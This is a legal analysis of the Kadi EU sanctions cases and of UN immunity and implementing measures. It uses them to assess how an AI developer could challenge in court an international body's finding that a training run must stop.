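# Judicial review of binding international decisions after Kadi, from terrorist listings to AI halt findings

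## How international decisions become binding on companies

In judicial review of binding international decisions, a national or regional court examines what a government does to carry out an order from an international body. The leading cases concern sanctions. From 1999 the United Nations Security Council required every state to freeze the assets of people and organisations it linked to the Taliban and, soon after, to al-Qaeda. Some of those people went to court, mostly complaining that nobody had shown them the evidence or let them answer it. In 2008, in *Yassin Abdullah Kadi and Al Barakaat International Foundation v Council*, the EU's highest court, the European Court of Justice, annulled the EU measure that froze the funds of Kadi, a resident of Saudi Arabia. The Security Council's order against him stayed in force.

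These cases bear on AI because some proposals would have an international body decide that an AI system has become too capable and that its training must stop. The developer would have obvious reasons to contest that decision in court, and the sanctions litigation is the closest thing to a precedent. The developer's options for challenging it depend on how the decision becomes binding on the company.

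### How the Security Council binds states

A treaty normally binds only the states that ratify it, and only to what they agreed. In Article 25 of the United Nations Charter of 1945, UN members make an unusually open-ended promise to "accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council", whatever those later turn out to be. The Council has fifteen members, and any non-procedural decision needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The rest of the UN's 193 members have no vote but must still comply.

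Before it can impose sanctions, the Security Council has to determine under Article 39 of the UN Charter that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so in practice the Council decides by vote what counts as one. Article 41 then lets the Council decide on measures short of armed force. Its examples are older kinds of sanctions against countries, such as cutting trade, rail links or diplomatic relations. But the article says only that the measures "may include" these, and the Council has used Chapter VII, which contains both articles, to freeze the bank accounts of individuals. A government cannot object that its banks are a domestic matter, because Article 2(7), which keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", makes an exception for these enforcement measures.

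Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter obligations prevail over conflicting obligations "under any other international agreement". On its face, that covers trade, investment and human rights treaties. It does not cover national constitutions, which are not international agreements. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties addresses domestic law, including constitutions, by barring a state (with one narrow exception) from using its own law to justify breaking a treaty. But that rule governs obligations between states. Domestic judges usually treat the constitution as the highest law, and may strike down a measure that international law requires. The government must then either disobey its own court or breach its obligations to other states, and much of the litigation arises from that conflict.

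### Decisions and recommendations

Much of what international bodies produce obliges nobody. Article 39 itself lets the Council either "make recommendations" or "decide what measures shall be taken". The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter, but under Articles 10 and 11 it can only recommend action to states, and it must refer a security question that needs action to the Council. (It does bind members on some internal matters, such as their share of the budget.)

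The distinction affects what a government can argue when a company challenges it in court. A government carrying out a binding decision can argue that it had no choice, and that the court should hesitate before putting the country in breach of its international obligations. It cannot make that argument about a recommendation, which it chose to follow. One sanctions regime can contain both kinds of text. UN Security Council Resolution 1333, adopted in December 2000, requires states to freeze the funds of bin Laden's associates "without delay". The Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023), which cover the same regime in its present form, only encourage states to pass the list of names on to banks.

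### From a listing to a frozen account

In Resolution 1267 of October 1999, the Council set up a Sanctions Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, which decides on each listing. A listing places a named person or entity on a UN sanctions list and obliges states to freeze their assets.

Under the UN Security Council guidelines, a state that wants someone listed submits a statement of case with supporting evidence, parts of which it may keep confidential to the committee. The person need not have been convicted of a crime or even charged with one, since the sanctions are preventive. The committee meets in closed session and decides by consensus, usually in writing. Members have ten full working days to object to a proposed name, and if none does, the listing takes effect. A member that wants more time can place a hold on the proposal. Holds expire after six months by default but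 can be extended by three, and a proposal still pending when the hold expires counts as approved. The UN Secretariat then publishes the updated list by the end of the next working day and notifies every state.

So far nothing has happened to anybody's money. A bank in Stockholm takes its orders from Swedish and EU law, and the Sanctions Committee has no power over it. What reaches the bank is an implementing measure, the domestic or EU law or order that gives the international decision effect on a person or company. Kadi's case, as the European Court of Justice set it out, has the whole sequence with dates:

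- On 19 December 2000 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1333.
- On 6 March 2001 the Council of the European Union, in which member governments sit, adopted a regulation that froze the funds of everyone whom the Sanctions Committee had designated and whose name stood in an annex. The regulation empowered the European Commission, the EU's executive, to update the annex as the UN list changed.
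- On 17 October 2001 the Sanctions Committee added Kadi to its list.
- On 19 October 2001 the Commission added Kadi to the annex.

EU regulations apply in every member state without further legislation, so from that moment any bank in the EU that held Kadi's money had a legal duty to block it. Al Barakaat, a foundation based in Sweden, went through the same steps the following month in three days, which is hardly long enough to examine a case. In May 2002 a new regulation replaced the first and also prohibited anyone from making funds or economic resources available to a listed person. It originally covered people and entities associated with bin Laden, al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Later amendments changed its scope, and the January 2023 consolidated version of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 881/2002* (2002) is directed at those associated with Islamic State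 and al-Qaeda.

For years, little more than a name came down this chain. After the 2008 judgment, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1286/2009* (2009) added a step in which the listed person receives the reasons sent by the Sanctions Committee and can comment on them. These reasons come as a short public summary, which is often the only material the implementing authority has on the case.

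### Direct application and legislation

Countries differ in how much domestic law is needed to make an international decision binding on companies. In monist systems, such as those of the Netherlands and France, a treaty in force can apply directly in the courts, provided its terms are precise enough for a judge to use. In dualist systems, of which Britain's is the standard example, a treaty binds the country internationally but doesn't change anyone's rights at home until the legislature passes a law to implement it.

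The United States falls in between. Treaties are federal law there, but private parties can generally rely only on those that are self-executing, meaning that courts can enforce them without further legislation. Which treaties qualify is hard to predict, and federal appeals courts have reached different results on similar immunity commitments. One treats the UN's main immunity treaty as self-executing, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration’s Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case*. Another held in 2022 that the immunity clause in the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) is not self-executing, according to the same blog's *U.S. Immunity of International Organizations Since Jam v. IFC*. Lawyers who represent the WHO wrote that article, and they object that the court never addressed an argument that would have made legislation unnecessary.

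A Security Council decision is one step further removed from domestic law than a treaty, because it is made under a treaty. The European Court of Justice observed that the Charter leaves members free to choose how they implement resolutions domestically. Many governments rely on a standing law that lets ministers or officials carry out Council decisions by order, without going back to parliament each time. This is quick, but it also gives claimants another way to challenge the order, because its validity depends on that law.

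### Three possible targets

Someone who wants to undo an international decision in court could sue the international body, challenge the implementing measure, or challenge the domestic power under which an authority made that measure.

A suit against the international body that made the decision almost always fails before a court considers the merits. Under the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946), the UN has "immunity from every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives that immunity. Its officials are immune for their official acts, and so are outside experts on UN missions, even after the mission ends. In return, the UN must provide some way to settle private-law disputes, such as those over contracts, and disputes involving officials who are immune. A complaint that the Security Council wrongly put someone on a sanctions list concerns the use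 of public power, so it does not fit easily within that duty.

The UN's immunity from national courts applies even when the claim alleges genocide. In 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 people in Srebrenica, a UN "safe area" where Dutch soldiers were the peacekeepers. Relatives of the victims sued both the UN and the Netherlands. The Dutch courts refused to hear the claim against the UN, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted that refusal in *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and Others v. the Netherlands* (2013). It reasoned that if national courts could judge operations under Chapter VII, individual states could interfere through those courts with the UN's central task. The court acknowledged that the relatives had no other court or procedure for their claim against the UN, but held that this did not lift the immunity either. Their claim against the Dutch state went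 ahead.

A New York judge applied the same treaty in 2025, in a suit by victims of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The Trump administration had told the court that UNRWA was not entitled to immunity, reversing the Biden administration's position. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog, the judge found the text unambiguous, gave little weight to either administration's view and dismissed the case. A lawyer for the plaintiffs told the Associated Press, in *Judge dismisses lawsuit claiming UN agency enabled Hamas’ deadly attack on Israel* (2025), that they would appeal. The appeal was pending in January 2026, when Torchinsky and Foley (2026), in *Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae*, urged the appeals court to defer to the executive on diplomacy and national security. If the court agreed, immunity in American courts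 would depend more on who is president.

International organisations outside the UN proper have less protection from lawsuits in the United States than the UN itself. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), villagers in India sued an arm of the World Bank that had helped finance a power plant. The US Supreme Court held that the general American statute on immunity gives international organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have, which has exceptions for commercial activity and for some wrongs committed on American soil. These exceptions have not helped claimants much so far. The villagers still lost because the core of the conduct had taken place outside the United States, as the Transnational Litigation Blog explains, and a suit against the WHO over its handling of COVID-19 failed partly because it concerned policy judgments. An organisation's charter can also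 set a different level of immunity, according to Justia's summary of *Jam*. The founders of a new AI body would therefore need to write the immunity they wanted into its treaty and make sure American courts could apply the clause. Even under the default rule, a decision that a training run must stop looks much more like a policy judgment than a commercial transaction.

The domestic measure that implements a UN decision is far easier to challenge than the decision itself. A court can review what its own authorities have done without the UN's consent, and it can grant an effective remedy because the domestic measure is what keeps the account frozen. The European Court of Justice reviewed the EU regulation but not the Security Council's resolution, and added that annulling the regulation would not challenge the resolution's primacy in international law. A claimant who wins this way therefore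 remains on the UN list, and their assets remain frozen in every other country that has its own measure.

With the third target, the claimant argues that the authority never had the legal power to make the measure, however fair the procedure. Kadi also argued that the treaty articles behind the EU regulation did not authorize it, but the judges held that three articles read together were enough. In Britain, the Supreme Court struck down asset-freezing orders on this kind of ground in 2010. A defect in the power can invalidate every measure made under it, which helps people who never sued, but a legislature can fix the defect by passing a clearer law.

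Successful challenges have nearly always used one of these two domestic routes, because the international body is immune from suit in national courts. Even without that immunity, a national court could not annul the body's decision for other countries.

### What a halt finding would be

In this report, a halt finding is a decision by an international body that an AI system has reached a set capability threshold. The decision obliges states to stop the system's training or use. No body can issue one today, because no treaty sets such a threshold or appoints anyone to apply it. The nearest existing power belongs to the Security Council, which could in principle declare a particular AI system a threat to the peace and order states to act against it under Article 41. But the Council would have no agreed threshold to apply, and the United States and China, where the leading developers are based,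 can each veto such a decision.

If states did create such a body, its findings would bind them but would not ordinarily bind companies, which do not sign treaties. A ministry or regulator, acting under a national statute, would order the developer to stop a training run and set out the penalties for not complying. Even a country that applies treaties directly would probably need legislation to set fines and provide for inspections. The government might also order the company that supplies the computing power to cut it off, which would put the cloud provider in the same position as a bank in a sanctions case. Either way, an authority would adopt an implementing measure, and a court would have jurisdiction over that authority.

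## Kadi I: the 2008 annulment of a UN-based asset freeze

The UN added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman living in Jeddah, to its list on 17 October 2001, five weeks after the attacks of 11 September. From 20 October, banks across the EU had to block his money. Nobody told him why. He could ask to be removed only through a government, which would then have to take the matter up with the government that had proposed listing him. His lawyers wrote to Saudi Arabia's representative at the UN in March 2002 but never got a reply.

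By then he had already asked the Court of First Instance, the lower EU court now known as the General Court, to annul the EU measure as it applied to him. He filed the case in December 2001, arguing that the measure breached his rights to a hearing, to property and to effective judicial review. Al Barakaat, the Swedish foundation, had filed a similar case eight days earlier together with three individuals. The Sanctions Committee, which had full discretion over removals, took all three individuals off its list during the litigation, and they withdrew from the case.

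### The 2005 ruling: a test against peremptory norms only

Kadi lost on every point in the Court of First Instance's *Kadi v Council and Commission* (2005). The court reasoned that the UN Charter does not bind the EU directly, because the EU is not a UN member. But its member states already had Charter obligations when they joined the EU, and they could not give it a freedom they did not have themselves. Article 307 of the EU's founding treaty also protected members' earlier agreements with outside countries. The court concluded that EU law itself required the EU to do whatever its members needed to obey the Security Council.

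The judges then found that the EU institutions had had no choice, because they could not change the UN's list or add a procedure for changing it. If the freeze violated Kadi's rights, the Security Council was therefore at fault, and a judgment against the regulation would in effect be a judgment against the resolution. The court held that it had no authority to give such a judgment.

The judges made a single exception for peremptory norms, or *jus cogens*, the few rules of international law from which no state may depart, even by treaty. The bans on genocide and slavery are standard examples. The judges reasoned that these norms bind the Security Council too, and that a resolution in breach of one would bind nobody, so they were willing to test the freeze only against these norms.

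On property, the judges held that only an arbitrary deprivation could breach a peremptory norm. They did not consider the freeze arbitrary, because it was temporary and left ownership intact, the Security Council reconsidered the sanctions every 12 to 18 months, and since December 2002 people on the list could apply for money to cover food, rent, medicine and legal fees. On the right to be heard, they saw no point in the EU hearing someone when nothing he said could change the outcome, and they held that the Sanctions Committee could keep the evidence from him on security grounds. On judicial review, they conceded that no court anywhere could examine whether the committee had its facts right. But they held that this gap did not breach a peremptory norm, because international law already allows comparable gaps, such as the immunity of foreign states.

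This exception drew criticism from opposing sides. Tridimas (2009), in *Terrorism and the ECJ*, points out that it is far from obvious that the rights to property and a fair hearing are peremptory norms. In his reading, the court treated every right Kadi relied on as peremptory but reviewed each one so lightly that the label made little difference. On appeal, Britain, France and the Netherlands argued that a right with recognised limits can't be a norm that allows no departure, and that EU courts should not review Security Council resolutions at all.

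If the 2005 approach had survived, an EU measure that copied a binding Security Council decision would have been almost impossible to challenge on rights grounds. A company would have been left arguing about whether the EU had followed its own procedures and copied the decision correctly.

### Maduro's opinion

Kadi appealed to the European Court of Justice. Before the judges decide, an advocate general publishes an independent proposal for the outcome. The advocate general is a member of the court but does not vote. On 16 January 2008 Advocate General Miguel Poiares Maduro proposed that Kadi should win. The court's press release, *Advocate General Poiares Maduro Suggests that the Court Annul the Council Regulation* (2008), summarises his reasons, which he repeated a week later in his proposal on the foundation's appeal.

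In that second opinion, Poiares Maduro (2008), in *Al Barakaat International Foundation v Council and Commission*, argued that the EU treaties had created a legal order of their own. He said EU courts should assume that the EU wants to honour its international commitments, but that EU law determines their effect within the EU and allows them to take effect only on terms compatible with its constitutional principles. Earlier cases supported this view. The court had once annulled part of the decision approving the World Trade Organization agreement because a side deal on bananas was discriminatory. In *Bosphorus*, in 1996, it had considered a complaint from an airline whose leased aircraft Ireland had impounded under UN sanctions on Yugoslavia. The airline lost, but the judges never suggested that the UN origin of the sanctions prevented them from reviewing the case.

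The EU institutions and Britain also argued that terrorism sanctions were a political matter unsuited to judges, or at least one that called for only the lightest review. Maduro thought courts should instead be most vigilant when people are frightened, because governments then come under the most pressure to override individual rights, especially those of people with little access to politics. He accepted that the threat of terrorism could weigh heavily in the balance between security and rights, but not that it should change the test.

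Maduro also wrote that the EU might not have needed to review the measure itself if the UN had had a genuine and effective independent tribunal, which it did not in 2008. This reasoning is a version of the equivalent protection doctrine, which the European Court of Human Rights developed further.

### The Court of Justice's reasoning

On 3 September 2008, thirteen judges of the European Court of Justice set aside the 2005 rulings and annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi and Al Barakaat. They dealt with another issue first, but their reasoning on rights closely follows Maduro's.

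One issue was whether the EU had the power to freeze Kadi's money at all. The two treaty articles on economic sanctions referred to relations with "third countries", and Kadi had no connection to any country's government. Maduro thought the articles were broad enough anyway. The court disagreed, but held that a third article, meant for filling gaps in the EU's powers, could supply the missing power. Tridimas supports the outcome on rights but finds this part of the judgment self-contradictory, because the judges said that the gap-filling article could not serve foreign policy aims and then let it do so indirectly. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, removed the problem by expressly allowing sanctions on individuals and groups. Any government that plans to enforce decisions against named companies would be wise to have similar wording in place before the first case.

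On the rights claims, the court reviewed only the EU regulation. It would not review the Security Council's resolution, even for compliance with peremptory norms, so in this respect it claimed less power than the lower court had claimed in 2005.

The court then held that international agreements binding the EU rank above ordinary EU legislation but below the founding treaties and fundamental rights, which share the same rank. Even if the UN Charter counted as such an agreement, it could therefore override an EU regulation but not the right to a hearing. Article 307, on which the 2005 ruling had relied, let a member state depart from some treaty rules, such as those on trade, to meet an earlier international obligation. The court held that it could never justify departing from the EU's founding principles, including respect for human rights.

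The remaining argument was that the Charter itself shields implementing measures from review. The court answered that members are free to choose how they implement resolutions, which leaves room for review by their own courts. This is probably the weakest step in the judgment. A state may choose how it freezes an account, but it must still freeze it, and a domestic judgment does not excuse a failure to do so under international law. The court more or less conceded this when it acknowledged that the resolution kept its primacy in international law.

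The judges also distinguished a decision from the year before, in which the European Court of Human Rights had refused to examine the conduct of UN-authorised missions in Kosovo. They reasoned that the missions' acts were the UN's own, whereas the EU itself had adopted the regulation against Kadi.

As a fallback, the Commission argued that EU judges should stay out as long as listed people had an acceptable opportunity to be heard at the UN. Since December 2006, they had been able to send removal requests directly to a UN "focal point", without persuading a government to make the request for them. The court replied that this reform had come after the regulation and was inadequate anyway. The process was still diplomatic. Applicants could neither appear nor send a lawyer, every member of the committee had a veto, and the committee did not have to give reasons for the original listing or for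 refusing to end it. EU courts would therefore carry out "in principle the full review" of measures like this one. Kadi's next case concerned what evidence that review required.

### Which rights the EU breached

The right to be heard was the easiest issue to decide. In nearly seven years, the Council of the European Union had given Kadi no evidence or reasons for the freeze, so he could not respond to the case against him. The regulation contained no procedure for providing them, either before or after the freeze.

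The Council maintained that judges should not examine the evidence against Kadi, so it filed none. The court said it therefore could not review the regulation at all, and found a breach of Kadi's right to judicial review.

The judges were more sympathetic to the EU on the right to property. They accepted that fighting terrorism can justify freezing someone's assets, even when the consequences are severe, and they took account of the exemptions for living costs. But they held that anyone facing so serious a restriction must have a reasonable opportunity to put their case to the authorities. Kadi had no such opportunity, so the freeze was an unjustified restriction of his property.

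All three breaches were procedural. The court did not decide whether Kadi had financed terrorism, and it said that the freeze might turn out to be justified.

The court also limited what fair procedure requires at the start. A first freeze has to come as a surprise, because a warning would give the person time to move the money. The authorities therefore need not give reasons or hold a hearing before they first list someone. They must give the reasons, as far as possible, when they list the person or as soon as possible afterwards, so that the person can decide whether to sue and can meet the deadline. Some material may stay secret for reasons of security or diplomacy, but the court held that judges must then find ways to protect it while still giving the person a fair procedure. It also held that a claim of national security does not exempt a listing from review.

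This exception exists because money can leave a bank account in minutes. A ministry that enforced a halt finding without warning would need a comparable reason, for example that the developer could copy the model to servers abroad if warned.

### The three-month delay

When the court annuls a measure, it is normally treated as if it had never existed. In this case, that would have unblocked the accounts of Kadi and Al Barakaat on the day of the judgment, and the judges worried that both would move their assets out of reach before the EU could adopt a new measure. They therefore kept the freeze in force for up to three months to give the Council time to correct the procedure.

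In October 2008 the Sanctions Committee released a summary of reasons for Kadi's listing, and the Commission forwarded it to him on 22 October. He sent his comments on 10 November. On 28 November the Commission adopted Regulation 1190/2008, which kept both him and Al Barakaat on the EU list. The regulation took effect as the three months ran out, so the freeze never lapsed.

After Kadi won in the EU's highest court, he received a short document and had less than three weeks to respond to it. He then challenged the new regulation in court. When a claimant wins on procedure alone, the authority can repeat the procedure properly and reach the same result. An AI developer that won this way might get its hearing and still be unable to restart the training run.

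### A retreat from international law?

Most observers welcomed the judgment. The best-known critic is Gráinne de Búrca (2009), who argued in *The European Court of Justice and the International Legal Order after Kadi* that it broke sharply with the EU's traditional embrace of international law. She compared it with *Medellín*, a 2008 case in which the US Supreme Court refused to treat a ruling of the International Court of Justice as enforceable domestic law. She expected other courts to follow the judgment's example when Security Council resolutions came before them, but thought the damage to the EU's image as a power with a distinctive commitment to international law was more important. Eckes, in *International law as the law of the EU*, describes harsh criticism of the court for unduly restricting the effect of international law in a series of cases, including *Kadi*.

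The criticism has some merit. The court focused mostly on the EU's own constitution, and it could have asked whether the freeze met the standards of fair procedure that international law recognises for everyone. Courts elsewhere could have borrowed that reasoning more easily, and it would have been harder to dismiss as Europe putting its own rules first. But the lower court had already judged the freeze by international law alone, and that test left Kadi without a remedy. To annul the freeze on that basis, the court would have needed a firm international rule that people on sanctions lists must get a hearing, and it isn't clear that one existed in 2008.

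Tridimas agrees that the court put the EU's own legal order first, an approach he calls "sovereignist", and thinks it was right to do so. The treaty provisions behind the 2005 ruling let member states set aside some EU rules to honour earlier international commitments. In his view, those provisions do not go so far as to require the EU to suspend fundamental rights for anything the Security Council might order in future. He also stresses that these resolutions worked like administrative decisions because they singled out particular people, which made access to a judge more important than it would be for a general policy. The same would be true of a halt finding, since it would concern one developer's system.

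Isiksel (2010) offers a more unusual defence, describing the judgment as an act of civil disobedience. On this account, the Security Council had misapplied the founding principles of the international order, and the court disobeyed it out of loyalty to those principles. This reading answers the charge that the judges did not care about international law, but it fits their own words less well, because they denied disobeying anything. The EU also avoided the penalty that civil disobedience usually brings, since Kadi's money stayed frozen throughout.

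### The danger to collective security

The more practical objection is that sanctions work only if every country applies them. If one large economy unfreezes an account, the money can leave through it. The Council had warned in the first round of the case that full judicial review could undermine the UN system set up in 1945. De Búrca's concern about the example set for other courts supports the same objection.

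Poiares Maduro answered that a judgment has legal effect only inside the EU, and that the ordinary international rules on breach of obligations would still apply to member states. This offers little reassurance, because he recognised that member states could not simply have replaced an annulled regulation with national freezes. The same EU rights would probably have bound them too. An immediate annulment could therefore have left a gap in the asset freeze across all 27 countries then in the EU.

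His other replies are better. The UN had reason to expect a defeat in court, since a monitoring team that advised the Sanctions Committee had warned in 2005 that the lack of any review might lead to one, and had named the European Court of Justice. He also thought it very unlikely that courts in some member states would treat measures implementing UN sanctions as immune from review, and cited decisions from Germany, Italy, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland. If the EU's judges had deferred, those courts might have ruled case by case and disagreed with each other, which would have been worse for the sanctions than a single ruling with a deadline.

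In a post on a King's College London law blog, written before Kadi's second case had ended, Morgan argues that pressure on the Sanctions Committee to reform had disproved de Búrca's prediction of a "pyrrhic victory", but adds that further change was still urgently needed. The UN improved its procedures after 2008, but how much of that was due to this judgment is harder to say, because the focal point dates from 2006, when Kadi's appeal was still pending, and other courts were hearing similar complaints.

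The judgment did not interrupt the sanctions against Kadi. The court had objected to the way the EU imposed the freeze, and the EU could correct that without defying the UN. If the EU had heard Kadi and found the evidence too weak to justify a freeze, it could not have released his money without defying the Security Council's binding order to keep it blocked.

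## Kadi II: how much evidence a court demands

The European Commission kept Kadi on the EU list in November 2008 using a summary of reasons about a page long, which was the only evidence it had against him. The listing originated with the United States, whose Treasury put Kadi on its own terrorism list on 12 October 2001. The United States then asked the UN to list him too. The Sanctions Committee writes its summaries using only material that the proposing state has agreed to release.

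Kadi disputed every allegation. He sent documents showing that Switzerland, Turkey and Albania had each dropped criminal investigations of him, and he asked to see the evidence behind the summary. The Commission replied on 8 December, ten days after adopting the new regulation. According to Bot (2013), *Opinion of Advocate General Bot*, it said that the 2008 judgment did not oblige it to disclose anything more, and that a preventive freeze required only reasonable grounds for suspicion. It gave the abandoned investigations no weight because criminal cases need stronger proof. Evidence too weak for a conviction can indeed justify a precaution, but the Commission had never seen the evidence against Kadi, so it could not tell whether the suspicion was reasonable.

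### The 2010 annulment

Kadi sued again in February 2009, and on 30 September 2010 the General Court of the European Union annulled the new regulation as it applied to him. The same court had rejected his first case in 2005, and the higher court had overruled it in 2008. In its press release, *The General Court annuls the regulation freezing Yassin Abdullah Kadi’s funds* (2010), the General Court acknowledged that criticism of the 2008 judgment was "not without foundation", but left it to the higher court to respond.

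The General Court then applied that judgment about as strictly as it could. The Commission had asked judges to check only whether Kadi had had a hearing and whether its view of his comments was unreasonable or plainly wrong. The court called this "a simulacrum" of judicial review, as quoted in Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial*. It held that judges had to examine the evidence and, indirectly, the Sanctions Committee's assessment of it, at least while the UN offered no effective judicial protection.

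The Commission fell well short of that standard. It had treated the committee's findings as binding, so it never seriously considered whether Kadi might be right, and it had refused him access to any of the evidence. The court also found the allegations too vague for Kadi to answer, and it asked whether a freeze that had lasted nearly ten years could still count as a temporary precaution.

In *Judgment of the EU General Court in Case T-85/09 KADI II* (2010), lawyers for the Council of the European Union complained that the court had not addressed what its ruling meant for the EU's dealings with the Sanctions Committee. They had a point, because the court was faulting the Commission for withholding papers it did not have. Nothing in the UN resolutions entitled the Commission to more than the summary.

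Kadi's money stayed frozen after he won in the General Court. A General Court judgment annulling a regulation takes effect only after the time for an appeal has run out or an appeal has failed, and the Commission, the EU Council and Britain all appealed. The freeze ended while the appeals were pending, because the Sanctions Committee removed Kadi from the UN list in October 2012 and the EU followed. In the final judgment in July 2013, the judges thought that an annulment could still help restore his reputation, even though the freeze was over.

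### Bot's case for limited review

Thirteen other governments supported the appeals. The EU Council and Ireland asked the Court of Justice to abandon its 2008 position that it could review such measures at all, but the Court refused. The remaining question was the standard of review, on which Advocate General Yves Bot sided with the governments.

Bot proposed that judges review the procedure strictly but the facts only lightly. They would check that the person had received reasons specific enough to answer, and that the Commission had properly considered the answer. On the facts, they would look only for a manifest error, meaning one plain enough to see without examining the underlying evidence. He thought strict procedural review would make up for much of the leniency on the facts, because an authority that has to give reasons and consider objections is less likely to get the facts wrong.

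Bot argued that terrorist financing runs through hidden networks, so governments have to act early, often well before anyone has committed a provable crime. Deciding whom to list also involves strategic judgments about which organisations to weaken and in which regions, and he thought judges should not replace those judgments with their own. He relied too on the Security Council's primary responsibility for peace, and did not want the EU to become a court of appeal from the Sanctions Committee. Because the UN had improved its procedures, notably by creating an independent Ombudsperson to examine removal requests, he argued that the EU could now presume that listings were justified.

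He even found support in the 2008 judgment, which had required "in principle the full review" of EU measures. He read "in principle" as allowing exceptions, and he saw terrorism as an obvious one.

His most practical argument concerned intelligence sharing. States had agreed only reluctantly to share confidential material with the Sanctions Committee. If the committee then had to pass it on to the EU, they might share less, and the quality of the listings would suffer. This is a real risk, and judges deciding a single case are badly placed to measure it.

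Bot's proposal is weak because an allegation can be both detailed and false. Someone who has not seen the evidence can rarely show that an allegation is manifestly wrong, and a fair procedure doesn't help much if nobody taking part in it knows what the evidence is. The presumption in favour of the UN was also generous here, because the Ombudsperson's office dates from December 2009, a year after the regulation Kadi was challenging. Bot found no manifest error in any of the allegations against Kadi and would have dismissed his case.

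### The 2013 test

On 18 July 2013 the Grand Chamber, a formation of thirteen judges that decides the court's most important cases, dismissed the appeals. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), it rejected Bot's light check on the facts, but it also corrected the General Court on several points. Its test begins with what the EU authority must do and then turns to the judges:

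1. The authority discloses the evidence that it has and relies on. At the very least, this means the summary of reasons.
2. It gives the person an effective chance to comment. After a first listing this can wait until the freeze is in place, but an authority that wants to keep someone on the list must do it before deciding.
3. It examines carefully and impartially whether the reasons are well founded, taking account of the comments and of any evidence in the person's favour. It also considers whether to ask the Sanctions Committee, and through it the proposing state, for more information.
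4. It states individual, specific and concrete reasons for its decision, though it need not reply to every comment in detail.
5. If the person sues, the court checks that the authority had the power to act, followed the procedure and gave sufficiently detailed reasons.
6. The court then checks whether the authority has substantiated at least one reason that is enough by itself to justify the listing.

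At the sixth step, the court disagreed with Bot. A listing needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis", so judges must check that the reasons are substantiated, not just that they would be convincing if true. The authority bears the burden of proof, because the listed person should not have to prove a negative. The authority can choose which evidence to produce, as long as it supports the reasons, and the court can ask for more. In practice, the authority has to prove only what the person disputes, since EU courts accept uncontested facts.

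The one-sufficient-reason rule favours the authority. If a summary contains five allegations and the authority proves one that is serious enough, the listing stands, even if the other four are baseless. The judges justified this by the freeze's preventive purpose. The rule gives authorities a reason to include every plausible allegation, while the listed person has to defeat all of them.

The judgment does not set a standard of proof such as "more likely than not". EU judges weigh each document by asking who wrote it, for whom and in what circumstances, and whether it looks reliable. Several pieces of indirect evidence can together prove a single reason. The judges have been more lenient where evidence was hard to collect, as in Syria during the civil war.

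### The five allegations

The General Court had treated the whole summary as too vague. The Grand Chamber assessed each allegation separately and found only the last, about Albania, too vague to use. It alleged that Kadi owned companies there that funnelled money to extremists or employed them in positions controlling company funds, and that Bin Laden had supplied working capital for four or five of the companies. The summary did not identify the companies or the extremists, or give any dates. Bot had considered the allegation precise enough, but it is hard to see how Kadi could have answered it except by accounting for every business he had ever owned in the country.

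The remaining allegations were specific enough for Kadi to answer, and he answered all of them.

Kadi was a founding trustee of the Muwafaq Foundation, a charity. The Sanctions Committee linked it to Makhtab al-Khidamat, an organisation that bin Laden had co-founded, and said that the foundation had joined al-Qaeda after Makhtab al-Khidamat dissolved in June 2001. Kadi admitted his role in the foundation's international strategy but denied any link to terrorism. He produced its founding documents, which described a humanitarian purpose, and papers indicating that it had ceased operations by 1998 at the latest. The Commission replied that the foundation might still have existed as a legal entity and so could have joined al-Qaeda. The court pointed out that nobody had produced any evidence that it had done so.

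In 1995 Talad Fuad Kassem, the leader of the militant group Al-Gama'at al-Islamiyya, allegedly said that the foundation had supported a battalion of foreign fighters in Bosnia. Kadi said that he had never heard of Kassem and knew of no such support. The Commission thought it irrelevant whether the two men knew each other. The judges had no way to check whether the alleged statement was true, so they could not rely on it.

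Kadi was a major shareholder in Depositna Banka in Sarajevo, where, according to the summary, planning sessions for an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia "may have" taken place. The General Court had objected to the word "may". The Grand Chamber accepted it because a listing can rest on suspicion, but held that the authority must show that the suspicion is justified. Kadi said that he had invested for commercial reasons after the Bosnian war, and he cited auditors' reports that showed no sign of terrorist funding. He also said that the Saudi authorities would have questioned him, as a Saudi owner of the bank, if they had suspected such a plot, and that they never had done so. Again the Commission had no evidence to rebut him.

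In 1992 Kadi hired Shafiq Al-Ayadi to run the foundation's European offices, on the recommendation of Wa'el Julaidan, who had fought alongside bin Laden in Afghanistan. Kadi admitted this but said that the European work was for refugees from the Balkan wars, that Julaidan had recommended Al-Ayadi for his humanitarian experience, and that he had no reason to suspect either man in 1992. The UN did not list them until 2001 and 2002. The Commission argued that all these men belonged to one network.

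This reason came closest to justifying the listing. The court said that the connection with the two men might have been enough for the first EU listing under the 2002 regulation. By November 2008, however, the hiring was sixteen years old, and without further evidence it could no longer justify a freeze. An authority therefore cannot keep renewing a listing on the same facts alone, even if they were enough at first. This would matter a great deal for a halt finding, because a developer can change a model substantially within months of the tests that triggered the finding.

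The Court of Justice found that none of the five allegations justified listing Kadi, and it upheld the annulment. The 2013 judgment went further than the 2008 judgment, which had faulted only the procedure. Relisting Kadi after 2013 would have required proof of the allegations against him.

### When the authority never received the evidence

The General Court had treated the missing evidence as a breach of Kadi's rights in itself. The Grand Chamber held that this was an error of law, because an authority does not violate anyone's rights merely by failing to disclose material that only the Sanctions Committee or the proposing state has. But the judges must then decide on the material before them, which is the summary of reasons, the person's comments and evidence, and the authority's reply. If that material does not show that a reason is well founded, they disregard that reason as a basis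 for the listing.

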